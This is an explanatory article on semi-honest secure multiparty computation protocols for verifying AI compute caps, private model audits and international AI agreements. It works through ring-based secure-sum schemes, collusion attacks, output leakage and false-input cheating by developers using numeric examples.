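# Semi-honest verification protocols for mutually distrustful AI developers and auditors

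## What joint verification requires and what the semi-honest assumption means

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is a branch of cryptography that lets several parties compute a function of their private inputs while revealing only the output. AI governance researchers are interested in it because outsiders want to check many claims about AI systems, but the systems' owners will not show them the evidence. With MPC, the parties could in principle learn whether a claim holds and nothing else.

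The most efficient MPC protocols assume that every party is semi-honest, or "honest-but-curious". Such a party follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. This assumption is reasonable for some business partners but doubtful for rival governments, so whether these protocols are suitable depends heavily on who wants to check what.

### A compute cap, a private audit and a treaty

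Suppose several AI developers have to show that their combined training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train their models, stayed under a cap last year. Each developer knows its own figure but would rather not publish it, since competitors could use it to guess how large its next model is. Everyone else only needs to know whether the sum is over or under the cap. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the verification of compute use as an unsolved problem and notes that any scheme would have to protect user data and intellectual property. Cloud providers may also want to show that nobody used their chips for an unreported training run.

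In some audits, the developer has a private model and the auditor has a private set of test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call this a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. P_M is what the model owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the model owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to hide from the model owner, and R_M is what the model owner needs from the evaluator. There is a privacy problem if P_M and R_E overlap, and it is mutual if P_E and R_M also overlap.

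A model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, can cost tens of millions of dollars to produce and can be stolen by copying, so developers keep them secret. Evaluators also have reasons for secrecy, though these get less attention. If test questions reach the developer, they can end up in training data, and a high score then means little. Questions on subjects such as cyberattacks may also be sensitive in themselves. Evaluators commonly send their questions through an interface that the developer runs, so they have only the developer's word that nobody keeps a log. Bucknall and colleagues give this as the reason why OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" questions of the ARC-AGI benchmark and never on the fully private ones. The developer may not need to read the questions, but it does want to know that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds, and the obvious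 way to find out is to watch the evaluation.

Rival states are the hardest case. Under a treaty on AI, each state would have to prove its own compliance and check the other's, making each both "Prover" and "Verifier", as the literature commonly calls these roles. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate declared from undeclared uses of compute. For declared uses, the Verifier checks what the Prover reports. For undeclared uses, it has to rule out both secret workloads in known data centres and data centres it doesn't know about. The distrust extends to the equipment used for verification. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, require that the Prover be unable to smuggle significant amounts of information past a device on the data centre's network cables, and that the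 Verifier be unable to extract the Prover's secrets through the same device.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers the possibility that states will spend billions of dollars to subvert the checks. Such a state is unlikely to follow a protocol exactly just because it agreed to.

The audit is the only one of these cases with a legal deadline. On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first US state to mandate independent safety audits of frontier AI models. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, an alert published that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the state requires annual audits starting January 1, 2028, for developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 operations. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may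 not make payment depend on the result.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* protects a developer's secrets through access restrictions rather than cryptography. The engrossed text, which preceded the governor's signature, gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The audit provisions contain no matching protection for an auditor's private test set.

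They also leave open how much the auditor must take on trust. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more heavily on what the company tells them, and they can rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

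### The ideal world and the real protocol

Suppose all the developers subject to the compute cap completely trusted some third party. Each could privately tell that party its compute figure. The third party would add the figures, compare the sum with the cap, announce "under" or "over", and reveal nothing else. Cryptographers call this imagined arrangement the ideal world. In reality there is no such third party, so the developers exchange messages with each other instead. A protocol is secure if no attacker can do more harm in the real exchange than in the ideal world.

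Comparing a protocol with the ideal world covers every security requirement at once, whereas nobody could be sure that a list of everything that must not go wrong was complete. In the ideal world, a party receives only its output, so it cannot learn anything else. It submits its input before it sees any result, so it cannot choose the input to fit the result. The trusted party computes correctly and gives everyone their output. Many practical protocols relax this last guarantee by letting a cheating party read its output and then abort, which means stopping the protocol before the others receive theirs. As Lindell (2020) explains in *Secure Multiparty Computation*, a survey of the field, people who build on MPC need not understand its inner workings, as long as they can say whether their system would be safe if an incorruptible outsider did the computation.

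For semi-honest parties, the formal definition is short. Let party i hold the input x_i and receive the output y_i, and let F be the agreed function. The party's view, V_i, consists of its input, its random choices and every message that it received. Let C be any set of parties who work together, up to whatever size the protocol allows for. The protocol is secure if there is an algorithm Sim, called the simulator, such that for all inputs

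{V_i for i in C}, (y_1, …, y_n) ≈ Sim(C, {(x_i, y_i) for i in C}), F(x_1, …, x_n)

where ≈ means that no feasible computation can tell the two sides apart with more than a negligible advantage. The simulator sees only the inputs and outputs of the parties in C, and from these it has to fabricate convincing views. If it can, the real messages taught those parties nothing new, because they could have produced equally good ones on their own.

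Even in the ideal world, the function's output can reveal private inputs, which is called output leakage. Suppose only two developers take part and the agreed function returns their total, 9 × 10^26 operations. The developer that entered 4 × 10^26 then knows that the other entered 5 × 10^26. No protocol can prevent this, because the trusted party's answer would reveal it too. The remedy is to agree on a different function. If the function returned only whether the total was under or over a threshold, the same developer would learn much less.

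### How parties misbehave, and how many of them work together

Cryptographers also consider two worse kinds of party than semi-honest ones, called malicious and covert. A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way, including by sending malformed messages, telling different parties different things, or stopping halfway. A covert party is willing to cheat only if its chance of being caught is low enough. Protocols for covert parties therefore come with a stated probability of detection, and they work best where a party caught cheating faces a fine or a ruined reputation. A covert party that escapes detection may get what it wanted, including another party's input.

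Compared with these, a semi-honest party hardly seems to be an attacker, but the assumption fits some situations. Companies may trust each other's conduct today and still worry that an intruder will later break into a partner's servers and read the stored messages. A semi-honest protocol protects against that. Stronger protocols also usually start from a semi-honest one, often by adding checks to it.

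The semi-honest assumption does not settle how many parties might collude. Parties collude when they pool what they have seen, or coordinate what they do, against the others. Semi-honest parties can do this by following every step of the protocol and sharing what they saw afterwards. The collusion threshold, usually written t, is the largest number of colluding parties against which the guarantee still holds. Protocols that assume an honest majority need t to be less than half of the n parties.

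Many MPC protocols use secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that are useless on their own. Suppose a developer wants to split the number 6 among three parties. It picks a random line that equals 6 at x = 0, say 6 + 4x, and does all arithmetic modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Parties 1, 2 and 3 receive the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 3 and 7 respectively.

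Party 1 learns nothing about the secret from its 10 alone, because exactly one line fits for every possible secret from 0 to 10, and all of these lines are equally likely. But if parties 1 and 2 combine their 10 and 3, only one line fits both, and they can read off the secret, 6, even though nobody sent a wrong message. The threshold is t = 1.

Forcing all three parties to prove that they followed the rules would not have helped, since two of them could still share information outside the protocol. Conversely, a protocol may keep each party's secrets even if all the others pool what they have seen, yet give a wrong answer if a single party sends a wrong message. The kind of misbehaviour and the number of colluders are separate assumptions, so calling a protocol "secure" means little unless both are specified.

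If fewer than a third of the parties are malicious, cryptographic protocols can compute any function and guarantee that everyone gets the correct output. The limit rises to just under half if the parties also have a broadcast channel, which prevents anyone from sending different messages to different parties. If half or more are malicious, protocols can still keep inputs private and outputs correct, but a malicious party can stop the others from getting their result.

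The eight developers under a compute cap have an honest majority as long as no more than three collude. That may be a safe assumption, though less so if several of them share an investor or a cloud provider. An audit and a treaty between two rival states each have only two parties, so one dishonest party is half of the total and protocols that need an honest majority are of no use.

### From the facts to the conclusion

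A compliance check has three steps, and the computation is only one of them. First, somebody turns facts about the world into an input, for instance by using chip records to work out how many operations a training run took. The parties then compute an output from their inputs. Finally, somebody draws a conclusion from the output, usually one that goes beyond the output itself.

| | From the facts to the input | From the input to the output | From the output to the conclusion |
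|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Each developer enters the operations it really used | The parties add the figures and compare the sum with the cap | A total under the cap keeps the risk acceptable |
| Private audit | The developer enters the model it really sells, and the auditor enters sound questions | The parties run the model on the questions and score the answers | A model with a good score is safe to release |
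| Treaty | Each state declares all its relevant workloads and data centres | The parties check the declared workloads against the rules | States that keep the rules do not endanger each other |

MPC's guarantees cover only the middle column. Moving from a semi-honest protocol to one that withstands malicious parties strengthens those guarantees but does not change the other two columns. Even the strongest protocol will compute correctly on a false input, because the trusted party in the ideal world would do the same.

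Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, also treat input privacy and input verification as separate problems, and list MPC mainly as a tool for input privacy. They give the example of a customer who cuts the date of birth out of a driving licence and shows the barman only that piece. The rest of the licence stays private, but the barman no longer has any reason to believe the date. Similarly, in the private audit, the developer could enter one version of its model and sell another, and Bucknall and colleagues note that it has a commercial incentive to do so.

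Much of the work of verifying a treaty also falls in the left-hand column. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals: confirming that declared models and outputs came about as claimed, that they have the required properties, that known data centres have no unexplained workloads, and that there are no hidden data centres. Only the second is mainly a matter of computing correctly on agreed inputs. Baker and colleagues explicitly leave the right-hand column to others. Verifiers could establish beyond doubt that a developer trained a model with fewer than X operations, or that the model scores below Y on a test of dangerous abilities, and still need a separate analysis of whether those limits address the danger.

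### Commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and enclaves

Designers of verification schemes combine MPC with a few other tools, or use those tools instead. One such tool is a commitment, a short string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it, so that its owner cannot later change the data unnoticed. A common method is to publish a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the data combined with a secret random number, which stops others from testing guesses about the data. Cankaya and colleagues use hashes this way to fix a record of all traffic in and out of a data centre, so that an auditor can later demand the data behind any hash.

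A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A developer could commit to its compute figure and then prove that the committed figure is below some limit. Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022) caution in *State of the Art Report* that proofs of computation in general show that the prover ran the program it was given, but not whether it was the right program to run.

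An enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a chip whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. Attestation is the chip's signed report of which software is running in the enclave. A developer and an auditor can load a model and a test set into an enclave and let only the score out, which is the idea behind the enclave pilots of 2026. Both then have to trust the chip and its maker. Cankaya and colleagues, with rival states in mind, designed their system so that the two sides never have to trust the same processor.

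## Secure summation step by step, and what colluding parties learn

Checking a compute cap takes very little computation, because the developers only have to add up their figures and compare the sum with a limit. They can do the addition with a secure sum, an MPC protocol designed to reveal the total of private numbers while hiding each number. Although sums are simple, the largest MPC protocols that anyone has run compute exactly these, as Corrigan-Gibbs notes in *Applications of MPC* (2025).

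### Four developers in a ring

Suppose developers A, B, C and D used 12, 30, 8 and 25 units of compute, and their joint cap is 60. They do all arithmetic modulo 1000, which is above any total they could reach. The protocol with the least overhead passes a running total round a ring. The version below follows the 2002 paper *Tools for Privacy Preserving Distributed Data Mining*, by Clifton, Kantarcioglu and colleagues.

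1. A picks a random number between 0 and 999, in this case 417, as a mask. It adds its own 12 and sends 429 to B.
2. B adds 30 and sends 459 to C.
3. C adds 8 and sends 467 to D.
4. D adds 25 and sends 492 to A.
5. A subtracts the mask and announces the total, 75, which is over the cap.

B learns nothing about A's input from the number 429. The mask was 417 if A used 12 units and 379 if A used 50, and A was equally likely to pick either mask. The same reasoning applies to the messages that C and D receive. The modular arithmetic is essential. With ordinary addition, B could infer from a message of 1005 that A used at least 6 units, because the mask cannot exceed 999.

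A knows the mask, but the only message it receives is 492, which is the mask plus the total. A simulator of the kind described in the previous section can therefore simulate the message each party receives by drawing a random number for B, C or D, and by adding the mask to the total for A. So no single semi-honest party learns more than the total and what follows from it, which means the collusion threshold t is at least 1.

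It is also no higher than 1. A knows that it sent B 429, and C knows that it received 459 from B, so together they can subtract one from the other to get B's input, 30. They can find D's input in the same way, since C sent D 467 and A received 492. B and D can do the same to find C's input. They can also find A's input by subtracting the announced total, 75, from 492 to get the mask, 417, and then subtracting the mask from 429 to get 12.

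Adjacent parties learn less by colluding. A and B together can work out that C and D used 33 units between them, but they could get that anyway by subtracting their own usage from the total. Of the six possible pairs, only A with C and B with D can break the protocol, and each of these pairs learns how much each of the other two parties used.

Every party in this attack sends the correct messages, so the victims cannot detect it. *Scalable Multi-Database Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage using Counting Bloom Filters* (Vatsalan, Christen and Rahm, 2017) describes a version of the ring in which an outside unit supplies the mask and learns the total. The outside unit and the first party to receive a message could still work together to unmask the sender's value. A cloud provider that hosts both A's and C's machines could also do the subtraction without telling either developer, and so could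 an eavesdropper if the developers didn't encrypt their messages.

### Splitting the inputs and changing the seating

In one family of repairs, each party splits its input into segments, and the ring runs once for each segment. *Privacy-Preserving k-Secure Sum Protocol* (Sheikh, Kumar and Mishra, 2009) gives the simplest version, in which each input has k segments and every party keeps the same place in the ring throughout. This takes kn messages for n parties.

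Splitting each input into k segments and summing one segment per round does almost nothing against collusion. A and C still sit on either side of B in every round, so they can do k subtractions instead of one and add up the results. A randomly chosen pair of colluders sits on either side of another party with probability 2/(n−1), and since their positions don't change between rounds, adding segments doesn't lower it. For eight developers, it is 2/7, or about 29%. Sheikh and colleagues instead calculate (2/(n−1))^k, which gives 0.7% for eight developers and four segments, but this would be correct only if a new pair of colluders were chosen at random each round. The paper also assumes that parties don't share the partial sums they receive, which excludes this attack.

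Changing the order of the parties between rounds is better. Clifton and colleagues had already proposed this in 2002, on the condition that no party has the same neighbour twice. Colluders can then recover a party's input only if they include all of its neighbours from every round.

This condition limits the number of rounds. Each party has n−1 possible neighbours and uses up two of them in each ring, so there can be at most (n−1)/2 rings, rounded down. Four developers get only one ring, so the repair does not help them. Five developers get two, for example A-B-C-D-E and A-C-E-B-D. Every pair has then been neighbours once, and recovering one developer's input takes all four of the others. Eight developers get three rings, which give each developer six of the other seven as neighbours, so six colluders may be enough to recover an input.

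*Changing Neighbors k-Secure Sum Protocol for Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Sheikh, Kumar and Mishra, 2010) presents a repair that drops the condition. In this "ck-secure sum", each party splits its input into n−1 segments, and the second party moves one place along the ring after each round. The paper claims "zero probability of data leakage" but analyzes only the case of two colluders.

With four developers, the claim holds against every colluding pair as long as the segments are uniformly random. B should draw two of its three segments at random from 0 to 999 and choose the last so that all three sum to 30 modulo 1000. If B instead split its 30 into 11, 7 and 12, two colluders who saw the 11 and the 7 would know that B used at least 18 units. The paper leaves the choice of segments to each party.

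With five or more developers, three colluders can be enough to recover another developer's whole input. With five, the seating orders in the four rounds are A-B-C-D-E, A-C-B-D-E, A-C-D-B-E and A-C-D-E-B. C's neighbours are B and D in the first round, A and B in the second, and A and D in the last two. A, B and D therefore see everything C sends and receives, and can work out its input without E's help. Adding more developers doesn't protect C, because its neighbours are still A, B and D.

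Sheikh, Kumar and Mishra (2010) acknowledge in a follow-up a month later, *A Modified ck-Secure Sum Protocol for Multi-Party Computation*, that more than two colluders can defeat the earlier version. Their new version uses n segments and moves the first party round the ring instead of the second. They claim that only n−1 colluders can now succeed, which is true for four developers but false for five. With five, the seating is A-B-C-D-E, B-A-C-D-E, B-C-A-D-E, B-C-D-A-E and B-C-D-E-A. C's only neighbours are once again A, B and D, so three colluders are enough. Because only one party moves and the others keep their order, most parties have only three different neighbours however many rounds there are.

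### Sending random shares to the other parties

Instead of passing segments round a ring, the parties can send them directly to each other before any adding starts. Urabe, Wang and colleagues (2007), in *A High Collusion-Resistant Approach to Distributed Privacy-preserving Data Mining*, designed a protocol in which a party's privacy holds unless all of the others collude against it. Boer and Kramer (2020), in *Secure Sum Outperforms Homomorphic Encryption in (Current) Collaborative Deep Learning*, set out its steps. For the four developers, with A collecting the results, it could go as follows:

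1. B splits its 30 into three random shares that add up to 30 modulo 1000. It keeps 512, sends 230 to C and sends 288 to D.
2. C splits its 8 into two shares. It keeps 641 and sends 367 to D. D does not split its 25.
3. Each of the three adds up what it now holds and sends the sum to A. B sends 512, C sends 641 + 230 = 871, and D sends 25 + 288 + 367 = 680.
4. A adds its own 12 to these and gets 2075, which is 75 modulo 1000.

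When A and C collude this time, they know two of B's shares, 512 and 230, but not the third. D's message of 680 contains that third share, but also D's own input. Subtracting the 367 that C contributed leaves 313, the sum of two numbers they don't know. From these values they can work out that B and D used 55 units together, but they could have got that by subtracting their own inputs from the total, so they learn nothing extra from the messages. Every other pair is in the same position, and in general the protocol withstands n−2 colluders.

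It matters that D adds everything up before it sends anything. In *A Distributed k-Secure Sum Protocol for Secure Multi-Party Computations* (Sheikh, Kumar and Mishra, 2010), each party also sends segments to all the others, but the parties then put the segments they hold through the ring one at a time, in shuffled order. The paper puts the probability of a leak to two colluding neighbours at zero for four or more parties, but says a majority must be honest.

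With four parties, two colluders can come very close to learning another party's input. Suppose B splits its input of 30 into 210 for A, 905 for C, 271 for D and 644 for itself, while D gives B a segment of 356 and keeps 821. A and C know the 210 and the 905. Because they sit on either side of both B and D, they also see every segment that B and D put into the ring. After setting aside the segments they supplied themselves, they are left with 644 and 356 from B, and 271 and 821 from D. One number in each pair belongs to B's input, so the input must be 30, 292, 580 or 742. A and C also know from the total that B and D used 55 units between them, which rules out every candidate except 30. With random segments and these inputs, the total rules out all three wrong candidates more than four times out of five.

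This protocol takes 2n²−n messages, or 28 for four developers. The protocol of Urabe and colleagues takes n(n−1)/2, or 6, and leaks nothing to any colluding pair.

No protocol can use fewer than 6 messages. Chor and Kushilevitz's *A communication-privacy tradeoff for modular addition* (1993) gives a protocol that withstands t colluders with n × ⌈(t+1)/2⌉ messages, where the brackets mean rounding up. It also proves that any such protocol needs at least ⌈n(t+1)/2⌉ messages if the pattern of who writes to whom doesn't depend on the inputs. The two figures are equal when t is odd. For t = n−2, the highest threshold that makes sense, the lower bound is n(n−1)/2, exactly the number that Urabe and colleagues use.

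The table compares the protocols for eight developers. It leaves out the messages that announce the result.

| Protocol | Messages | For eight developers | Fewest colluders, out of eight, who can recover an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ring | n | 8 | 2 |
| k-secure sum, four segments | kn | 32 | 2 |
| ck-secure sum | n(n−1) | 56 | 3 |
| Modified ck-secure sum | n² | 64 | 3 |
| Rings that never repeat a neighbour | n × number of rings | 24 | 6 |
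| Random shares (Urabe and colleagues) | n(n−1)/2 | 28 | 7 |

Some of the protocols that send the most messages are therefore among the weakest. A protocol can also save messages by giving each party fewer shares. Boer and Kramer mention a common recommendation to set the threshold at around the natural logarithm of n, because larger conspiracies are unlikely. That makes sense for a thousand strangers, or for deep learning, where the parties repeatedly add up millions of numbers. For eight developers, the threshold would be about two, even though several of them may share an investor. They need 16 messages to protect against three colluders and 28 to protect against six. Since each message is a single number, they have no good reason to choose less than the maximum.

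None of these protocols checks whether the parties' inputs are true. Authentication codes can catch altered messages, and some summation protocols check that each input lies in an allowed range, but they don't detect a false input within that range.

### Masks from a dealer, and sums computed by servers

Each party needs to send only one message if the parties receive random masks in advance that add up to zero modulo 1000. Chou, Kliewer and Yener (2026) study this arrangement in *Private Sum Computation*. With masks of 417, 208, 951 and 424, the four developers would publish 429, 238, 959 and 449. Anyone can add these up and get 75 modulo 1000, because the masks cancel out. The protocol is secure against up to n−2 colluding parties, even if they work with whoever does the adding.

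Chou and colleagues prove that such a scheme needs at least n−1 independent random masks to leak nothing. They also find that tolerating a limited leak would reduce the randomness needed but would not allow shorter messages. Their model assumes a source for the masks, which is hard for distrustful parties to agree on because a dealer who kept a copy of the masks could work out every developer's input from the published numbers. The protocol of Urabe and colleagues uses extra messages to avoid needing a dealer.

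Large systems usually reduce the number of messages by having each participant split its number between two or three servers, which add up the shares and publish the total. Participants never have to contact each other, so millions can take part. But the collusion threshold now depends only on the servers. If there are two and they pool their shares, they learn every participant's input, as Corrigan-Gibbs warns. He also notes that all parties in an MPC typically run the same software, so an attacker who finds a bug in it may be able to break into all of them at once. This would have the same effect as all the parties colluding, so the number that would have to collude is not always a good measure of how hard an attack is.

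### What the total itself gives away

The protocols so far can at best match the ideal world, where the total can still reveal a party's input. If A, C and D collude, they can subtract their combined 45 units from the total of 75 and learn that B used 30. No protocol that announces the total can prevent this, which is why Chou and colleagues consider only coalitions of up to n−2 parties. With only two parties, each can learn the other's input this way without colluding, so a sum can't keep two rival states' figures secret from each other.

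Between these extremes, the total leaks a little about everyone. The leak is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. *On the generic structures of the protocols for quantum auction* (2026) gives the leak for inputs that are equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99, each containing about 6.6 bits. The total of two such inputs reveals 0.721 bits about each of them to an outsider. This falls to 0.316 bits with three inputs, 0.163 with five, 0.076 with ten and 0.015 with fifty. With n inputs, the leak shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n but never reaches zero.

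Colluders can subtract their own inputs from the total, so they learn what an outsider would learn from the sum of the remaining inputs. Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, prove that what colluders learn does not depend on the values they enter. A party's protection depends on the number of "spectators", the participants who are neither colluding nor under attack. If the inputs follow a normal distribution and there are s spectators, the total reveals ½ log₂(1 + 1/s) bits about a single target. With four spectators this is 0.161 bits, almost the same as the figure above for five uniform inputs.

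When A and C collude against B, the only other party is D. A and C know that B and D used 55 units together, so B's figure is between 0 and 55. If they previously thought it could be anything from 0 to 99, even a perfect protocol has reduced the possibilities from 100 to 56.

Baccarini and colleagues focused on salaries, particularly a study of the gender pay gap in Boston whose designers recommended at least five contributors. Using a realistic distribution of salaries, they find that keeping the loss below 5% of the information in an input takes five spectators, and keeping it below 1% takes 24. Eight developers could therefore stay below 5% if no more than two colluded, but they could not reach 1% however few colluded.

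These numbers are probably too optimistic for AI developers because they assume that all inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. If everyone knows that one developer is far bigger than the others, the total roughly reveals that developer's input. Inputs near the ends of the possible range are also less protected than those in the middle. If the four developers' total had been 3, everyone would have known that none of them used more than 3 units.

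Repeating the sum can be much worse for privacy. Suppose D leaves the agreement and the other three add up the same figures again. The total falls from 75 to 50, so everyone can see that D used 25 units. D can't prevent this, because it takes no part in the second sum. Similarly, if a developer corrects a mistake in its records and the group repeats the sum, the difference between the totals is the size of the mistake.

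Baccarini and colleagues recommend that about half of the spectators take part in both runs. The second run then adds only about 30% to the target's information loss from the first, whether or not the target takes part again. With ten spectators and a 60% overlap, the additional loss is 52% for a target that takes part once and 24% for one that takes part twice. With a 40% overlap, it is 18% for a target that takes part once and 40% for one that takes part twice. To allow for this additional loss, they raise the number of spectators needed for the 5% limit from five to seven, so a group of eight developers stays within the limit only if none of them collude.

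A compute agreement can't easily follow this advice, because it needs the same developers to take part every time. Its advantage over the salary example is that, if the developers report new figures each year, the difference between two annual totals combines the effect of D's departure with changes in everyone else's use. Subtracting the totals gives D's exact figure only when the other inputs stay the same, so the developers should be particularly reluctant to rerun a sum for the same period with fewer participants.

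### Releasing only "over" or "under"

The developers could instead agree to release only whether the total exceeds 60. The table shows what different coalitions can conclude about the others from each kind of output.

| Who pools information | From the total, 75 | From "over the cap" |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | B, C and D used 63 together | B, C and D used more than 48 together |
| A and C | B and D used 55 together | B and D used more than 40 together |
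| A, C and D | B used 30 | B used more than 15 |

B now keeps most of its secret even when all the others collude. The answer "under" can reveal more. If the cap had been 80, A, C and D would have learned that B used at most 35 units. But a yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit on average. Giving only a yes-or-no answer also makes D's departure much less revealing. The change from "over" to "under" would show that D's compute had put the total over the cap, but not that D had used 25 units.

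Clifton and colleagues describe a simple way to do this with the ring. D keeps the last running total, 492, instead of sending it to A, who holds the mask, 417. They then run a separate MPC comparison protocol, which tells them whether the difference is above the cap without showing either of them the other's number. This requires more computation than adding. It also lets A and D learn the exact total by pooling their numbers, whereas collusion between these two neighbors was harmless in the original ring. To prevent this, all the developers would have to hold shares of the total and carry out the comparison together.

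Repeating the comparison with different caps can reveal the exact usage that a single comparison hides. Suppose A, C and D can do this, and know that B used between 0 and 99 units. They first set the cap at 94, which is their own total of 45 plus 49. The answer is "under", so B used at most 49. They then set it at 69, and the answer is "over", so B used at least 25. Each question halves the range, and after seven questions they know that B used exactly 30. Even without collusion, nine answers are enough for everyone to find the total if no developer can have used more than 99 units.

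Something similar can happen unintentionally. If the developers check their cumulative compute for the year every month, the month in which the answer changes from "under" to "over" shows when they reached 60 units. An agreement with several tiers, such as a warning level below the cap, reveals which tier the total falls into. Adding random noise to the total before the comparison would make these answers reveal less, but would sometimes produce the wrong verdict when the total is near the cap.

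If semi-honest parties fix all the parameters in advance, the leakage from a series of runs consists of the outputs of all the runs, taken together. *BlindStep* (2026), a protocol for joint reasoning over private data, includes such an analysis and a warning that even one-bit outputs can reveal coarse information about the inputs if these are related from one run to the next. The analysis no longer applies if a party chooses the parameters of one run after seeing the output of another, as A, C and D did with their caps. Developers who want to keep the protection a yes-or-no answer gives therefore have to agree on the caps and dates of the checks before the first one takes place.

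## Why a correct protocol can give a false answer

The four developers in the ring used 12, 30, 8 and 25 units of compute, so their true total of 75 exceeds the cap of 60. Suppose B enters 10 instead of 30. A sends 429 as before, B sends 439, C sends 447 and D sends 472. A subtracts the mask, 417, and announces 55. The arithmetic is correct, but the group passes the check despite exceeding the cap by 15 units.

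The colluders in the previous section learned too much but did not change the total. B colludes with nobody and sees nothing it shouldn't, but everyone else gets a wrong answer.

### Ways to produce a wrong total, or none

B can also understate its total by leaving work out. If its 30 units consist of a 20-unit training run in one data centre and 10 units of work in another, it can omit the training run, enter 10 and send the same 439. The other developers can't distinguish between an omission, an invented figure and a clerical error.

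C could enter its true 8 but tamper with the running total. It receives 459 from an honest B and should send 467. If it sends 447 instead, the total again comes out as 55. C affects the total only through the difference between the number it receives and the number it sends, so sending 447 has the same effect as entering −12, which is 988 modulo 1000. In a single ring, any tampering by B, C or D is equivalent to entering a false input, though sometimes an impossible one.

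A has more power than B because it sees the total before anyone else. It can receive the correct 492, work out that the total is 75, and announce 55. B had to decide how much to understate without knowing what the others had used, and if it had taken off only 10 units, the group would still have been over the cap. A doesn't have to guess, because it can always announce a total under the cap. It can also tell B one total and C another, which they will discover only if they compare the totals they were given. Nix (2012) points out in *Efficient Incentive Compatible Secure Data Sharing* that a party that receives the result first and must pass it on has an incentive to lie about it, if it wants to be the only one that knows the truth.

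Any party can also stop early. If B sends nothing, nobody gets a total, and C can't tell whether B or the network failed. If A stops after receiving 492, only A knows the total.

| Deviation | Example | What the other developers see | Possible in the ideal world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figure | B enters 10 instead of 30 | A normal run and a total of 55 | Yes |
| Omission | B leaves out a 20-unit training run | A normal run and a total of 55 | Yes |
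| Altered running total | C sends 447 instead of 467 | A normal run and a total of 55 | Yes, unless the trusted party rejects −12 |
| False announcement | A learns that the total is 75 and announces 55 | A normal run and a total of 55 | No |
| Early stop | A learns that the total is 75 and announces nothing | No result | Only if the ideal world allows aborts |

A semi-honest protocol has no step for detecting any of these, because its security proof assumes they don't happen. The developers will notice if there is no result, but the protocol doesn't identify who is responsible.

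An implausible total may still raise suspicion. If the announced total were 25, an honest B would know it was wrong, because B itself entered 30. A total of 975 would look to everyone like a negative number. But a total of 55 looks ordinary, so A can subtract its own 12 and infer that the other three used 43 units, when they actually used 63. A could object only if it already had a fairly good estimate of its rivals' compute, in which case it would have less need for the protocol.

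### The trusted party would believe the lie too

Protocols for malicious parties can prevent A's false announcement. They can't prevent B's false input, and the reason lies in how cryptographers define security.

Security against malicious parties is also judged by comparison with the ideal world, where the attacker may give the trusted party any input it likes on behalf of the parties it controls.

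Suppose an attacker controls B and follows every instruction of a secure protocol, but uses 10 as B's input instead of 30. The matching attacker in the ideal world gives the trusted party 10. In both worlds, A, C and D receive 12 + 10 + 8 + 25 = 55. B also learns the same in both, because a simulator that knows only the 10 and the 55 can fabricate all the messages B receives. The real attacker has therefore done nothing that an ideal attacker couldn't do, so the protocol is still secure by definition.

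Adding a rule to the definition that a secure protocol must reject false inputs would not fix this, because no protocol could satisfy it. A developer that used 30 units but enters 10 runs the same program on the same number as a developer that really used 10, so everything the others see has the same probability distribution in both cases. If they reject the liar with probability p, they also reject the honest developer with probability p. This is true for any function, any number of rounds, and any number of honest developers taking part.

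The protocol can check the compute figure B enters only if the others have information about B's compute from a source B doesn't control, such as a meter reading signed by a chip. It can then confirm that the figure matches the reading, but whether the reading is right depends on the hardware and inspections.

Cryptographers already know about this problem. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, say that nobody can force a party to use its true input, and give an example of when this matters. In an election, what a voter enters is the vote, almost by definition. But if a senator asks colleagues how they intend to vote on a bill, they may later vote differently. A compute figure is like the colleagues' answers, because it describes something outside the protocol and may not match it.

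Designers of practical systems therefore tend either to assume that inputs are truthful or to limit the damage false ones can do. *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (2021) uses payments to make cheating in an MPC unprofitable, but it assumes truthful inputs because a payment scheme can't generally detect false ones. *SCIF* (Su, Bangalore and colleagues, 2025) describes arbitrary inputs as a simple attack that can make a secure sum useless, and its system requires each participant to prove that its input lies in an agreed domain. If the developers had to prove that their inputs were between 0 and 99, B could still enter 10, but it could lower the total by at most the 30 units it really used. Without the range check, B could lower the total by any amount and so hide the other developers' use as well.

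*Sharing in a Trustless World* (Nguyen, Asghar and colleagues, 2021) goes further by giving the checkers some outside knowledge. In its system, DataRing, organisations answer queries about their private datasets, and the servers already know a random sample of each organisation's true records. An organisation doesn't know which records were sampled, so it can't safely change many of its records. To have a 95% chance of passing the first check, an organisation with 500,000 records has to use at least 97.15% of its true data.

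This works because somebody obtained a true sample beforehand, which Nguyen and colleagues assume the law requires. They also trust each organisation to state the size of its dataset honestly, but a developer trying to evade a compute cap would lie about that size.

### Learning the result and withholding it

A can stop early with an advantage because one party in the ring gets the total first. A protocol that gave everyone the result at the same moment would remove this advantage, but there is no general way to do this if half or more of the parties may be malicious.

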